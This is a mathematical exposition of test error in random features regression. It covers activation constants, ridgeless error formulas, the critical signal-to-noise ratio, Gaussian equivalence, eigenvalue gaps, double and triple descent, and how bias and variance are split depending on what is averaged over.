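Each label is the sum of three parts. The first is a linear function of x whose coefficients have squared length r². The second is a random nonlinear function of variance F², whose distribution must be Gaussian and unchanged by rotations of x. An example is a quadratic form in x with independent Gaussian coefficients, minus its mean. The third is label noise of variance τ². Below, σ² stands for F² + τ², and the signal-to-noise ratio is r²/σ². The test error again includes the noise in the new labels. Mei and Montanari leave this noise out, so their errors are lower by τ².

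### Two constants for each activation

For random θ and x the number θ·x/√d is close to a standard Gaussian variable g. An activation can therefore be split into a constant, a multiple of g and a remainder:

$$\varphi(g)=\mu_0+\mu_1 g+\text{remainder},\qquad \mu_0=\mathbb E[\varphi(g)],\quad \mu_1=\mathbb E[g\,\varphi(g)].$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with g and has variance $\mu_*^2=\mathbb E[\varphi(g)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2$. The constant has no effect on the limiting error. The limiting ridgeless error depends on the activation only through the linear-to-nonlinear ratio $\zeta^2=\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$, the variance of the linear part divided by that of the remainder.

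ReLU keeps the positive half of g, so μ₀ = 1/√(2π), μ₁ = 1/2 and the mean square of φ is 1/2. The remainder then has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091, and

$$\zeta^2=\frac{1/4}{1/4-1/(2\pi)}=\frac{1}{1-2/\pi}\approx 2.75 .$$

About 73 per cent of the variance of a ReLU feature comes from its linear dependence on the input. The absolute value function has μ₁ = 0, so a fit on absolute-value features learns nothing about a linear target in this limit.

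### From two equations to an error

The test error is a sum of traces of products of random matrices. To compute these traces, Mei and Montanari place Z and its transpose in one large matrix with p + n rows, and add blocks with adjustable coefficients. Each trace is then a derivative of the logarithm of this matrix's determinant with respect to one of the coefficients, so they only need the limit of that logarithm. Two unknown numbers determine the limit, one for the features and one for the samples.

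Call them $h_p$ and $h_n$. In the paper they are values of complex functions, but at the point where the error formula uses them they are purely imaginary, and their sizes satisfy two real equations:

$$\frac pd=t\,h_p+h_ph_n+\frac{\zeta^2h_ph_n}{1+\zeta^2h_ph_n},\qquad
\frac nd=t\,h_n+h_ph_n+\frac{\zeta^2h_ph_n}{1+\zeta^2h_ph_n},$$

with $t^2=\lambda np/(\mu_*^2d^2)$.

These equations count directions. A ridge fit follows the strong singular modes of Z closely and the weak ones hardly at all, so each mode counts as fitted to some degree between 0 and 1. The quantity $d\,t\,h_p$ is the number of feature directions left unused, and $d\,t\,h_n$ is the number of sample directions left unfitted. (Divided by n, the second is the χ of Rocks and Mehta.) Subtracting the first from p or the second from n gives the same number, the effective number of fitted directions. The two remaining terms divide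 this number between the linear and nonlinear parts of the features. The linear part receives du directions, where

$$u=\frac{\zeta^2h_ph_n}{1+\zeta^2h_ph_n}$$

is also the share of each true linear coefficient that the fit recovers on average. The nonlinear part receives $d\,h_ph_n$. With a penalty, the error is a ratio of polynomials in $h_ph_n$, ζ², n/d and p/d.

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the number of fitted directions rises to min(n, p), the most that the matrix allows. Let m = min(n, p)/d. The two equations collapse into one for u, which is a quadratic in disguise:

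$$u+\frac{u}{\zeta^2(1-u)}=m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{S-\sqrt{S^2-4m}}{2}\quad\text{with}\quad S=1+m+\frac1{\zeta^2}.$$

The published ridgeless error is a ratio of polynomials of up to the fifth degree. Written in terms of u it simplifies a good deal. With fewer features than samples it is

$$\text{test error}=\frac{r^2(1-u)+\sigma^2}{1-p/n}\qquad(p<n),$$

and with more features than samples

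$$\text{test error}=\frac{r^2(1-u)^2+\sigma^2}{1-u^2d/n}+\frac{r^2(1-u)+\sigma^2}{p/n-1}\qquad(p>n).$$

The first formula is the one for linear features, with u replacing p/d as the share of the signal that the features capture. In the second formula, u depends on n/d but not on p, so the first term is the error of an infinitely wide model and the second is the error added by having only p features.

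Suppose n = 2d, p = 4d and the features are ReLU, with r² = 10 and σ² = 1. Then m = 2, S = 3.363 and u = 0.772. The first term is 1.521/0.702 = 2.17 and the second is 3.28/1 = 3.28, for a total of 5.45.

When ζ² is very large and m < 1, the quadratic gives u = m, and both formulas reduce to those of Rocks and Mehta for linear features. When n and p both exceed d, u tends to 1 and the formulas do not reduce to the linear ones. The error still contains σ²/(1 − p/n) or σ²/(p/n − 1), whereas linear features give the same error for every p above d. A fit without a penalty uses the nonlinear part of the activation to reproduce the labels, however weak that part is, and this requires very large weights.

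### The shape of the curve

The table gives the test error of ReLU features without a penalty, again for r² = 10 and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero gives an error of 11.

| p/n | n = d/4 | n = d | n = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 11.0 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges | diverges |
| 2 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| no limit | 8.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

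In every column, the ReLU model's error diverges only at p = n. With linear features, the error is infinite for every p ≥ n when n = d. When n = 2d, the linear-feature error has no peak and settles at 2. The ReLU model's error comes near 2 only with many times more features than samples. In the first column, where samples are scarce, the activation makes little difference.

Near the peak, on either side, the error is roughly (r²(1 − u) + σ²)/|1 − p/n|. Since u is always below 1, the error diverges even when the labels are noiseless and the target is exactly linear. Mei and Montanari attribute part of this divergence to the bias, whereas Rocks and Mehta do not.

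Before the peak, the curve can have the dip of the classical account, which linear features with equal input variances lack. The first few nonlinear features each capture about the same amount of signal and later ones capture less, because u flattens as p grows. Differentiating the formula for p < n shows that the error has a minimum below the threshold exactly when

$$\frac nd>\Big(1+\frac1{\zeta^2}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}}\Big).$$

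For ReLU and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, this means n > 1.5d. Only the last column meets this condition, and its dip is shallow, with a lowest error of about 10.3. With less data, the error rises from the first feature onward.

Beyond the peak, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/(p/n − 1), so the error falls with every added feature and the infinitely wide model has the lowest error in the interpolating phase. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (2021), which works out how wide such a model must be to perform like the corresponding kernel method, draws the same conclusion from the theorem. Whether the infinitely wide model is best overall depends on the signal. For ReLU at n = d, the infinitely wide model beats predicting zero only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds about 0.62.

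Mei and Montanari compare the formula with simulations using ReLU features. In one comparison, the target is linear and noise-free, there are three samples per input dimension, and a penalty of 10⁻⁸ approximates zero. For r² = 1, the formula gives an error of 1 with no features, 0.62 at p = n/2, 0.17 at p = 2n and 0.028 for very large p. The simulated points, each averaged over 20 runs, lie close to the theoretical curve even at d = 100 and n = 300. Like Rocks and Mehta's simulations, these draw their data from the distribution the theorem assumes, so they test only how quickly the error approaches its limit.

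### How an exact fit can behave like a penalised one

A model that fits noisy labels exactly reaches an error of 2.2, of which the noise alone accounts for 1. In the wide limit, one can see why from the kernel, which is the average product of two samples' features over very many features.

For two different samples x and x′, the numbers θ·x/√d and θ·x′/√d are almost uncorrelated, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The linear parts of the activation contribute μ₁²x·x′/d to the kernel, and the remainders contribute almost nothing. For a sample paired with itself the remainder contributes its full variance, μ∗². Leaving aside the constant μ₀², the n × n kernel matrix of the training inputs is therefore approximately

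$$\mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^{T}}{d}+\mu_*^2\,I .$$

An interpolating fit solves a linear system with this matrix. Ridge regression on the raw inputs solves a system of the same form, with its penalty in place of μ∗². So the fitted function is the sum of the smooth linear function that ridge regression would produce and n narrow spikes, one at each training input, which make up the difference between that function and the recorded label. A new input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs, so it falls on none of the spikes and its prediction is the ridge prediction. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. The activation supplies the penalty without an explicit ridge term, and the size of the penalty relative to the linear part is μ∗²/μ₁² = 1/ζ².

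The built-in penalty also removes the divergence of ordinary regression at n = d, where the error is now 4.3.

An explicit penalty λ adds to the one already there. The total becomes

$$\frac{1}{\zeta^2}\Big(1+\frac nd\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\mu_*^2}\Big).$$

### The critical signal-to-noise ratio

To find the best total, we can treat the true coefficient vector as random with squared length r², because the inputs favour no direction. The labels then have covariance r²XXᵀ/d + σ²I, and the best linear prediction uses this matrix. The ratio of its second coefficient to its first is σ²/r², the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio.

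The interpolating fit uses the ratio 1/ζ². If the signal-to-noise ratio is below ζ², the built-in penalty is too small and an explicit one makes up the shortfall. Setting the total equal to the ideal gives the best choice,

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu_*^2}=\frac dn\Big(\frac{\zeta^2}{\mathrm{SNR}}-1\Big).$$

If the signal-to-noise ratio is above ζ², which is 2.75 for ReLU, the built-in penalty is already too large. The formula then gives a negative λ, and the best allowed value is zero.

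At n = 2d and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 (r² = σ² = 1), the wide ReLU model without a penalty has an error of 1.50, and the best penalty, λ = 0.88μ∗², lowers this to 1.41. At a ratio of 10 (r² = 10, σ² = 1), the unpenalised error is 2.17, and a penalty that doubles the built-in one raises it to 2.82. Ridge regression on the raw inputs with the ideal penalty would have an error of 1.84.

Mei and Montanari call the change a phase transition. They state it for the wide limit, with a threshold that appears to depend on the amount of data:

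$$\rho_*=\frac{\omega^2-\omega}{(1-\frac nd)\,\omega+\frac nd},$$

where ω is the negative root of $\omega^2+(\zeta^2\frac nd-\zeta^2-1)\,\omega-\zeta^2\frac nd=0$. The dependence cancels. Rearranging the quadratic gives

$$\omega^2-\omega=\zeta^2\Big[\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\omega+\frac nd\Big],$$

and dividing by the bracket leaves ρ∗ = ζ² for every n/d, in agreement with the argument from the covariance.

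The preprint's Proposition 5.2 reverses the two inequalities, but its proof and figures have them right. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) also have them right in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory. They conclude that above the threshold a fit must interpolate, or nearly interpolate, to reach the lowest possible error, because any appreciable penalty makes the prediction worse.

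The threshold applies only to very wide models. Just beyond p = n, a small penalty removes the peak at any signal-to-noise ratio, so the best penalty there is positive.

### The error floor

As with linear features, the nonlinear part of the target counts as noise, and more data does not change this. When n and p are both large multiples of d, with p much larger than n, the error is approximately

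$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac dn\Big)+r^2\Big(\frac{d}{\zeta^2n}\Big)^2 ,$$

and it tends to σ² = F² + τ². Even with noise-free labels the model never gets below F².

In the proportional limit, there are too few samples and features to learn a general quadratic function, even though ReLU features can approximate any reasonable function if there are enough of them. A general quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, while the numbers of samples and features grow only in proportion to d. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000 samples, there are about 500,000 quadratic coefficients to estimate.

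The model can learn only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part of the features acts only as a penalty. Bartlett and colleagues state the general result that replacing the nonlinear features with a linear map plus independent noise does not change the limiting error.

### Exact errors against classical bounds

An exact formula also makes it possible to judge earlier bounds from learning theory. The classical ones use uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between test and training error for the fitted weight vector by the largest such gap over all weight vectors up to a given length. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated this largest gap for Mei and Montanari's model with a linear target, allowing squared lengths up to 1.5 times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. They also calculated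 the largest gap over only those vectors that fit every label exactly.

For very wide models the rates, as n/d grows, are as follows.

| Quantity | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all vectors | grows like (n/d)^½ | falls like (n/d)^−½ |
| Worst case over interpolating vectors | tends to a constant | falls like (n/d)^−1 |
| Actual error, above the noise | falls like (n/d)^−1 | falls like (n/d)^−2 |

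Yang and colleagues estimated these exponents by fitting straight lines to their formulas on logarithmic scales. The two exponents in the last row also follow from the approximation above, in which the noise contributes σ²d/n and the signal contributes a term proportional to (d/n)².

With noisy labels, the classical bound becomes useless as data accumulate, although the actual error keeps improving. Each spike has to absorb the noise in one label, which adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared length of the weights. The squared length therefore grows in proportion to n, as Yang and colleagues found, and the set of vectors that the bound must cover grows with it. The spikes hardly affect new predictions, but a bound based only on length cannot account for that. Restricting the worst case to interpolating vectors improves the bound, but it still stays a constant above the noise level, while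 the true error approaches that level.

The dependence on p is simpler, since all these quantities approach their wide limits at the rate 1/p. For the actual error, the difference from the limit is the second term of the ridgeless formula.

### The gap between a vanishing penalty and none

Mei and Montanari prove their theorem for a fixed positive penalty, letting n, d and p go to infinity first and shrinking the penalty afterwards. Computing $Z^{+}y$ on a real dataset reverses this order, since the penalty is zero while the dataset is still finite. The two orders could give different results if, at some large but finite size, a few singular values of Z were so close to zero that they would strongly affect the solution without a penalty. Mei and Montanari conjectured that the limits can be exchanged, and the simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ suggest the same.

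Yang and colleagues work with the minimum-norm interpolator itself, but they assume the exchange without proving it. They also assume that the smallest singular value of the suitably scaled feature matrix stays above a fixed positive number when p > n. They expect both assumptions to be provable with substantial technical work, and remark that heuristic derivations often rely on such conditions without stating them. Their theorem also requires a twice-differentiable activation, although their figures use ReLU.

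Other results address the missing step for much wider models. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* gives explicit lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for networks far wider than the dataset. The exchange requires this kind of control, but in the proportional limit, which these bounds do not cover. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) treats the exact minimum-norm interpolator with more features than samples, and shows that under its conditions ZZᵀ is invertible with high probability. It then derives an upper bound on the error, which can confirm that the error stays under control away from p = n but not the value of the limit.

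The doubt concerns only the mathematics of the ridgeless case. In practice, any floating-point computation discards the smallest singular values, which has much the same effect as a tiny penalty.

### Beyond the sphere

The other restriction, to inputs on a sphere, matters more in practice because such inputs vary equally in all directions and images do not. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, proved a version that makes no assumption about how the data arose. They hold the training and test sets fixed, including the labels, so the first-layer weights are the only source of randomness. Their limit depends on the data through the expected products of features between every pair of inputs, and the solution of a single scalar equation replaces $h_p$ and $h_n$. The result confirms an earlier conjecture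 under the extra condition that the feature matrices do not grow too large.

They compared the formula with fits on four small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), using 1,500 training images, 1,000 test images and a sine activation. The predicted and measured errors agree closely across widths and penalties. Real images are a stronger test than simulations with spherical inputs. However, the formula requires a calculation on large matrices and does not reduce to a simple function of n/d and p/d that would give a phase diagram. The theorem also needs a fixed positive penalty, so it does not settle the exchange of limits, and it needs features with mean zero, which excludes ReLU unless its mean is subtracted first.

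*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) drops the proportional limit and approximates the test error at finite n and p, with a bound on the error of the approximation. The formula uses the eigenvalues of the feature map, which measure how strongly the features respond to each component of a function, and requires the features to satisfy a concentration condition. If there are d equal eigenvalues for the linear directions and a very long tail of tiny ones for everything else, the formula reduces to the two ridgeless expressions in u given above as the penalty goes to zero.

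Their result guarantees that the approximation is off by only a small percentage of the error, so it remains accurate even in problems where the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate and a fixed absolute discrepancy would swamp it. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which extends the method to a second model trained on the first one's predictions, adds that the result holds for each fixed target function and even for inputs of infinite dimension. The target's nonlinear part can therefore lie along a few directions that the features represent well, whereas Mei and Montanari's theorem required that part to be random and to favour no direction.

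## Why nonlinearity moves the boundary: evidence from eigenvalues

Linear random features can fit every training label only if d and p are both at least n. With a nonlinear activation, p ≥ n is enough, whatever the input dimension.

The effect of nonlinearity already appears with one input coordinate. Take two samples, x = 1 and x = 2, with labels 1 and 3, and two linear features that multiply the input by 1 and by 2. The feature matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its columns are proportional, so the second prediction is always twice the first, and the least-squares predictions are 1.4 and 2.8. Applying tanh to each entry changes the rows to (0.762, 0.964) and (0.964, 0.999). The columns are no longer proportional, which gives the fit a second direction, and the weights 11.2 and −7.8 fit both labels exactly. The weights are large because the features vary little along that second direction.

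Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, calculated the same effect for large random matrices. They fitted random features to labels of pure noise, so that the training error measures only how much the model can memorise. Without a penalty, the share of the label variance left over is

$$1-\frac{\min(d,p)}{n}\ \ \text{(linear features)},\qquad 1-\frac pn\ \ \text{(any other activation)},$$

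or zero where the expression is negative. With d = n/2 and p = n, linear features leave half the variance unexplained and nonlinear features leave none. In the simulations that confirmed the formula, each activation was a different random fifth-degree polynomial. The calculation also shows that a nearly linear activation can use its slight nonlinearity only if the ridge penalty is very small.

### Replacing the activation with noise

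The calculations behind these results rest on a replacement called Gaussian equivalence. Recall that an activation splits into a constant μ₀, a linear part with coefficient μ₁ and a remainder of variance μ∗². Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainder with independent noise:

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{\theta_j\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d}\right)\ \longrightarrow\ \mu_0+\mu_1\frac{\theta_j\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d}+\mu_*W_{ij},$$

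where the $W_{ij}$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, unrelated to the inputs and the feature vectors. If the features of new samples get the same treatment, the limiting training and test errors do not change.

The remainder can be treated as independent noise even though it depends on the inputs. For ReLU it equals |g|/2 − 0.399, where g is the same number that appears in the linear part. However, the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated. With d = 100, the cosine between two random feature vectors is typically about 0.1, so the linear parts of the two features have a correlation of about 0.1, while their remainders have a correlation of about 0.009. A prediction adds up many such remainders, each with a small weight, so by a central limit theorem their sum is nearly Gaussian.

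Different authors proved different versions of this. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari state the theorem that, for ridge regression with any fixed positive penalty, the Gaussian model has exactly the same limiting test error as the nonlinear one. They omit the proof because it is a simpler version of the proof of their main result. They also simulated the Gaussian model at d = 100 and n = 300, with μ₁ and μ∗ set to their ReLU values, and the errors fell on the curve calculated for real ReLU features.

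In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) prove a central limit theorem that bounds how far a few weighted sums of features, together with the quantities that determine the label, can be from jointly Gaussian. The bound depends on the feature vectors and the fitted weights, none of which may be too large. It covers activations with three derivatives and, with slower convergence, those with only a bounded slope, such as ReLU. The theorem applies to a single layer of features. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that it extends to inputs produced by deep networks with weights learned from the data, and support this with experiments on image generators trained on the CIFAR photographs.

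Learned weights make any such proof difficult because they depend on the features being replaced. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, handled this by replacing the features with Gaussian ones, one training sample at a time, and showing that all n replacements together have a negligible effect. Their theorem covers the training and test errors for any smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss used in classification, with a strongly convex penalty. It requires an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, which admits tanh and excludes ReLU. They regard this restriction as a limitation of the proof, and in their ReLU simulations at d = 200 and n = 600, the nonlinear and Gaussian models already gave nearly identical errors.

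### Where the replacement fails

All these theorems let n and p grow in proportion to d. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied the case where n and p grow like d² instead. At d = 50 and n = 1,250, they fitted ReLU features to two targets for which the Gaussian model predicts the same error. The prediction was correct for the first target, a polynomial with random coefficients, whichever loss they used. For the second, a function of a single direction in the input, it was correct when the training and test losses were both the squared error, but failed when either was a classification loss.

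With that much data, the model can learn a quadratic function. If the target depends on one direction, the fitted prediction contains a multiple of g² − 1, where g is the input along that direction. The Gaussian model matches the variance of this term but not its strongly skewed distribution. Squared errors are unaffected because they depend only on means and covariances. Wen and colleagues adapt the Gaussian model to other losses by leaving the few special directions unchanged and replacing only the rest with Gaussians. The problem does not arise for these targets in the proportional limit, because the model learns only their linear part.

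The equivalence can also fail when the inputs form clusters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance can then give the wrong test error, for instance if the clusters have different covariances. Real data often have clusters, so for such data the equivalence is an approximation that needs testing, although several groups have found it accurate on real images.

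### Counting ranks

Under Gaussian equivalence, the boundary at p = n follows from counting dimensions. Leaving aside the constant, the feature matrix is the sum of two n × p matrices:

| Part | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| linear | $\mu_1X\Theta^{T}/\sqrt d$ | min(n, p, d) |
| noise | $\mu_*W$ | min(n, p) |

Here Θ is the p × d matrix of feature vectors. The linear part passes through d dimensions, so its rank cannot exceed d. The noise has no such limit, and for any nonzero μ∗, however small, the sum has the same rank as the noise, min(n, p), with probability one.

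With any nonlinear activation, the training error therefore falls to zero once p reaches n. Rocks and Mehta give the same explanation for why the boundary is at p = n for every value of d.

The test error depends on how close the smallest nonzero eigenvalues come to zero. Rank alone does not explain why the boundary at n = d disappears, because rank is the same for a strong nonlinearity and a very weak one.

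### The eigenvalues as n grows

Pennington and Worah derived an equation for the whole eigenvalue distribution of $Z^{T}Z/n$, with Gaussian inputs, Gaussian feature vectors and an activation whose mean is zero. They expanded the traces of powers of the matrix, showed which terms survive in the proportional limit, and summed those terms. The result is a fourth-degree polynomial equation. Apart from the overall scale, the activation enters it only through its linear share,

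$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2}=\frac{\zeta^2}{1+\zeta^2},$$

which is 1 for a linear activation and 0 for the absolute value. In simulations with several activations, the measured distribution approached the calculated one as the matrices grew.

At a linear share of 1, the eigenvalue distribution matches that of a product of two Gaussian matrices. At a share of 0, it is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes an n × p matrix of independent noise. Absolute-value features have a linear share of 0, so their eigenvalue distribution does not depend on d.

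The table shows how the spectral gap, the distance from zero to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, changes as the number of samples grows. It assumes ten features per input dimension (p = 10d), scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The values come from solving the previous section's limiting equations for $h_p$ and $h_n$ with a negative penalty, because the solution breaks down exactly when the penalty cancels the smallest eigenvalue.

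| n/d | Linear (share 1) | Tanh (share 0.92) | Absolute value (share 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.17 |
| 10 (n = p) | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

For linear features, the gap closes at n = d and reopens, and nothing happens at n = p. For absolute-value features, the gap closes only at n = p. Tanh is 92 per cent linear, but its gap also closes only at n = p and is still 0.60 at n = d.

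In the tanh column, the linear part supplies a strong direction for every sample while n is below d. At n = d, its weakest direction has almost no strength, but the noise part adds roughly (1 − 0.92) × p/n = 0.8 to the eigenvalue in every direction, so no eigenvalue is near zero. Past n = d, the linear part already spans all d of its dimensions, so each further sample adds a direction that exists only in the noise. The spectrum then splits into d large eigenvalues from the linear part and a group of small ones from the noise.

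Removing the d sample directions and the d feature directions that the linear part occupies leaves approximately a matrix of pure noise with n − d rows and p − d columns. This matrix is square when n = p, so the gap closes there. With more samples, the matrix becomes tall and the small eigenvalues move away from zero. As n grows without limit, p − d of the eigenvalues approach 0.08 and the other d lie between about 4.4 and 16.

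d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, compared this calculated spectrum with simulated tanh features at p = 10d, and the two already matched at d = 100. They describe the noise part as an implicit regulariser of the linear part. They also point out that the left edge of the group of large eigenvalues, unlike that of the whole spectrum, does reach a minimum at n = d. What is left of the linear boundary is a weakness in one part of the spectrum, and with enough label noise it still shows in the test error.

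### Two peaks in one curve

Their main experiment used d = 100 inputs and p = 1,000 random features, with a linear target, a ridge penalty of 10⁻³ and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, so the noise had five times the variance of the signal. They varied the number of samples, n, and averaged ten runs for each of four activations. When the labels are very noisy, the error plotted against n can have two peaks, a linear one at n = d and a nonlinear one at n = p. A more linear activation raises the linear peak and lowers the nonlinear one. The behaviour changes abruptly when the activation becomes exactly linear.

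The ridgeless formulas of the previous two sections give limiting errors for the same set-up (r² = 1, σ² = 5, p = 10d). These errors include the noise in the new labels, which d'Ascoli and colleagues leave out, so predicting zero gives an error of 6.

| n/d | Absolute value | ReLU | Tanh | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 12.0 | diverges |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
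| 3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 (n = p) | diverges | diverges | diverges | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 5.3 |

Only tanh has two peaks here. Its error climbs to about 12 near n = d, drops to 9.4 at n = 3d and rises again towards the divergence at n = 10d. The absolute value has no linear part, so it has no linear peak, and the linear activation has only the linear peak. For ReLU the linear peak has shrunk to a shoulder, where the error rises quickly up to n = d and more slowly afterwards. The shoulder becomes a peak in a wider model. With p = 100d, the ReLU error is 6.9 at n = d/2, 7.5 at n = d and 7.3 at n = 2d, and d'Ascoli and colleagues show a clear peak at n = d for that width.

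They call the shape "triple descent", but concede that the error usually doesn't fall before the first peak. For every activation in the table, the error starts at 6 with no data and rises to the first peak.

D'Ascoli and colleagues give ReLU a linear share of 0.5, while Pennington and Worah give it 0.733. Both numbers are correct, but they use different definitions. D'Ascoli and colleagues divide the variance of the linear part by the mean square of the feature, which includes the constant μ₀², while Pennington and Worah subtract the mean first. The constant does not affect the limiting error, so 0.733 is the figure to compare with 0.92 for tanh.

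### Why the linear peak needs label noise

With a signal twice as strong as the noise, d'Ascoli and colleagues find a peak for tanh only at n = p. Without noise, the linear peak vanishes for every activation. The error formula for p > n explains this. Its first term, the error of an infinitely wide model, is

$$\frac{r^2(1-u)^2+\sigma^2}{1-u^2d/n},$$

where u is the share of the true linear coefficients that the fit recovers. At n = d the denominator becomes 1 − u², which is small if the activation is nearly linear and u is therefore close to 1. The noise σ² in the numerator stays the same size, and for tanh at n = d it is multiplied by 2.25. The signal term also shrinks as u approaches 1, and faster than the denominator. Without noise, the total error of the tanh model with p = 10d falls smoothly, from 0.54 at n = d/2 to 0.17 at n = d and 0.03 at n = 2d.

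The small singular values at n = d are those of the input matrix. The signal reaches the labels through the inputs, so each small singular value shrinks the signal's contribution along its direction, and dividing by that value recovers the true coefficient. Label noise doesn't pass through the inputs, so the division magnifies it.

The nonlinear peak occurs even without label noise, because at n = p the fit also magnifies the part of the signal that the features miss. This peak comes from the second term of the error formula, the error added by having only p features, and its size depends on the particular random feature vectors drawn. The linear peak depends on them far less, and for purely linear features with n > d the fitted function doesn't depend on them at all.

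The fitted weights show the same division. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the length of the weight vector w, which peaks at n = p and has no peak at n = d unless the activation is linear. They also calculated the length of Θᵀw, the coefficients of the linear function the model implements, which peaks at n = d. A large weight vector can therefore occur with moderate linear coefficients, or a moderate one with large coefficients.

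### Ridge penalties and averaging

Two common remedies for overfitting reduce the nonlinear peak but barely change the linear one. d'Ascoli and colleagues show this for ReLU features with p = 100d, first by increasing a tiny ridge penalty and then by averaging the predictions of ten models fitted to the same data with independently drawn feature vectors.

The effect of an explicit penalty depends on the eigenvalues it adds to. At n = p the smallest eigenvalues are zero, so even a tiny penalty is large by comparison. At n = d the activation already acts as a penalty, of about 0.08 for tanh features of unit variance, so an explicit penalty of 10⁻³ increases it by only about 1 per cent. The linear peak is the part of the error that remains despite this built-in penalty, and a much larger explicit penalty does lower it. According to the formula for very wide models, adding a penalty of 0.08 reduces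 the tanh error at n = d from 11.4 to 9.1. The insensitivity that d'Ascoli and colleagues report therefore holds for small penalties.

Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the second term of the error formula. For p > n, the prediction of a model with p features equals that of the infinitely wide model plus a random deviation, which depends on the draw of the feature vectors and is zero on average. Averaging over ten independent draws divides the expected squared deviation by ten but does not change the wide model's error. For tanh with p = 10d, this lowers the error just before the nonlinear peak, at n = 9d, from 51 to 10. At n = d, where the wide model accounts for nearly all the error, the error falls only from 12.0 to 11.5. All ten models share the same noisy labels and the same weak input direction, which cause an error that averaging cannot remove.

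### The two peaks on images

d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the random-feature calculation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 10 × 10 pixels, which keeps d at 100, and used tanh features with a penalty of 10⁻⁵. Both peaks were still there, at n = d and n = p, and the error curve changed little. The spectrum changed more. With Gaussian inputs, a gap separates the large eigenvalues of the linear part from the small ones of the noise part, and with the digits the two groups run into each other.

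The peaks therefore do not need two cleanly separated groups of eigenvalues. This result supports the theory outside its assumptions, though only on one dataset of small, simple images. The location of the linear peak is less certain than that of the nonlinear peak because it depends on how the variance is spread over the input directions. Earlier work on linear regression found two linear peaks when the inputs had two groups of directions with different variances, and the networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had no clean peak at n = d.

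## Why the calculations disagree about bias and variance

At p = n, all the calculations for nonlinear features give the same diverging test error, but they divide it differently between bias and variance. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari report that both bias and variance diverge there. Rocks and Mehta find that only the variance diverges, while the bias keeps falling as features are added. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) find that the bias falls until p = n and then stays constant.

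The calculations are all correct. Bias is the gap between the truth and an average prediction, so its value depends on what one averages over. A random-feature fit has three random elements: the label noise, the training inputs and the random map. Mei and Montanari average over the noise alone, Rocks and Mehta over the noise and the inputs, and d'Ascoli and colleagues over all three.

### One fit, three values for the bias

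Suppose the features are linear, there is no label noise, the signal variance is 1, d = 4n and p = 0.9n, for instance with 1,000 samples, 4,000 input dimensions and 900 features. The features capture a share p/d = 0.225 of the signal and miss 0.775. Dividing the missed part by 1 − p/n = 0.1 gives a test error of 7.75, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

The labels have no noise, so refitting with the same inputs and map gives the same weights every time. Averaging over label noise therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. All 7.75 is bias, and the variance is zero.

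The missed part of the signal is independent of the features and has mean zero. So if we keep the map fixed and average the fitted weights over new training sets, we get the best weights these features allow. The bias is therefore the size of the missed signal, 0.775. The variance is the same as in ordinary regression with noise of that size, 0.775 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.975.

Finally, the map can be redrawn as well. The best function that one map allows is the projection of the true weight vector onto a random 900-dimensional subspace. All directions are equally likely, so the average of these projections is 0.225 times the true vector. The average prediction therefore misses a fraction 0.775 of every true coefficient, and the bias is 0.775² = 0.601. The variance is 7.149.

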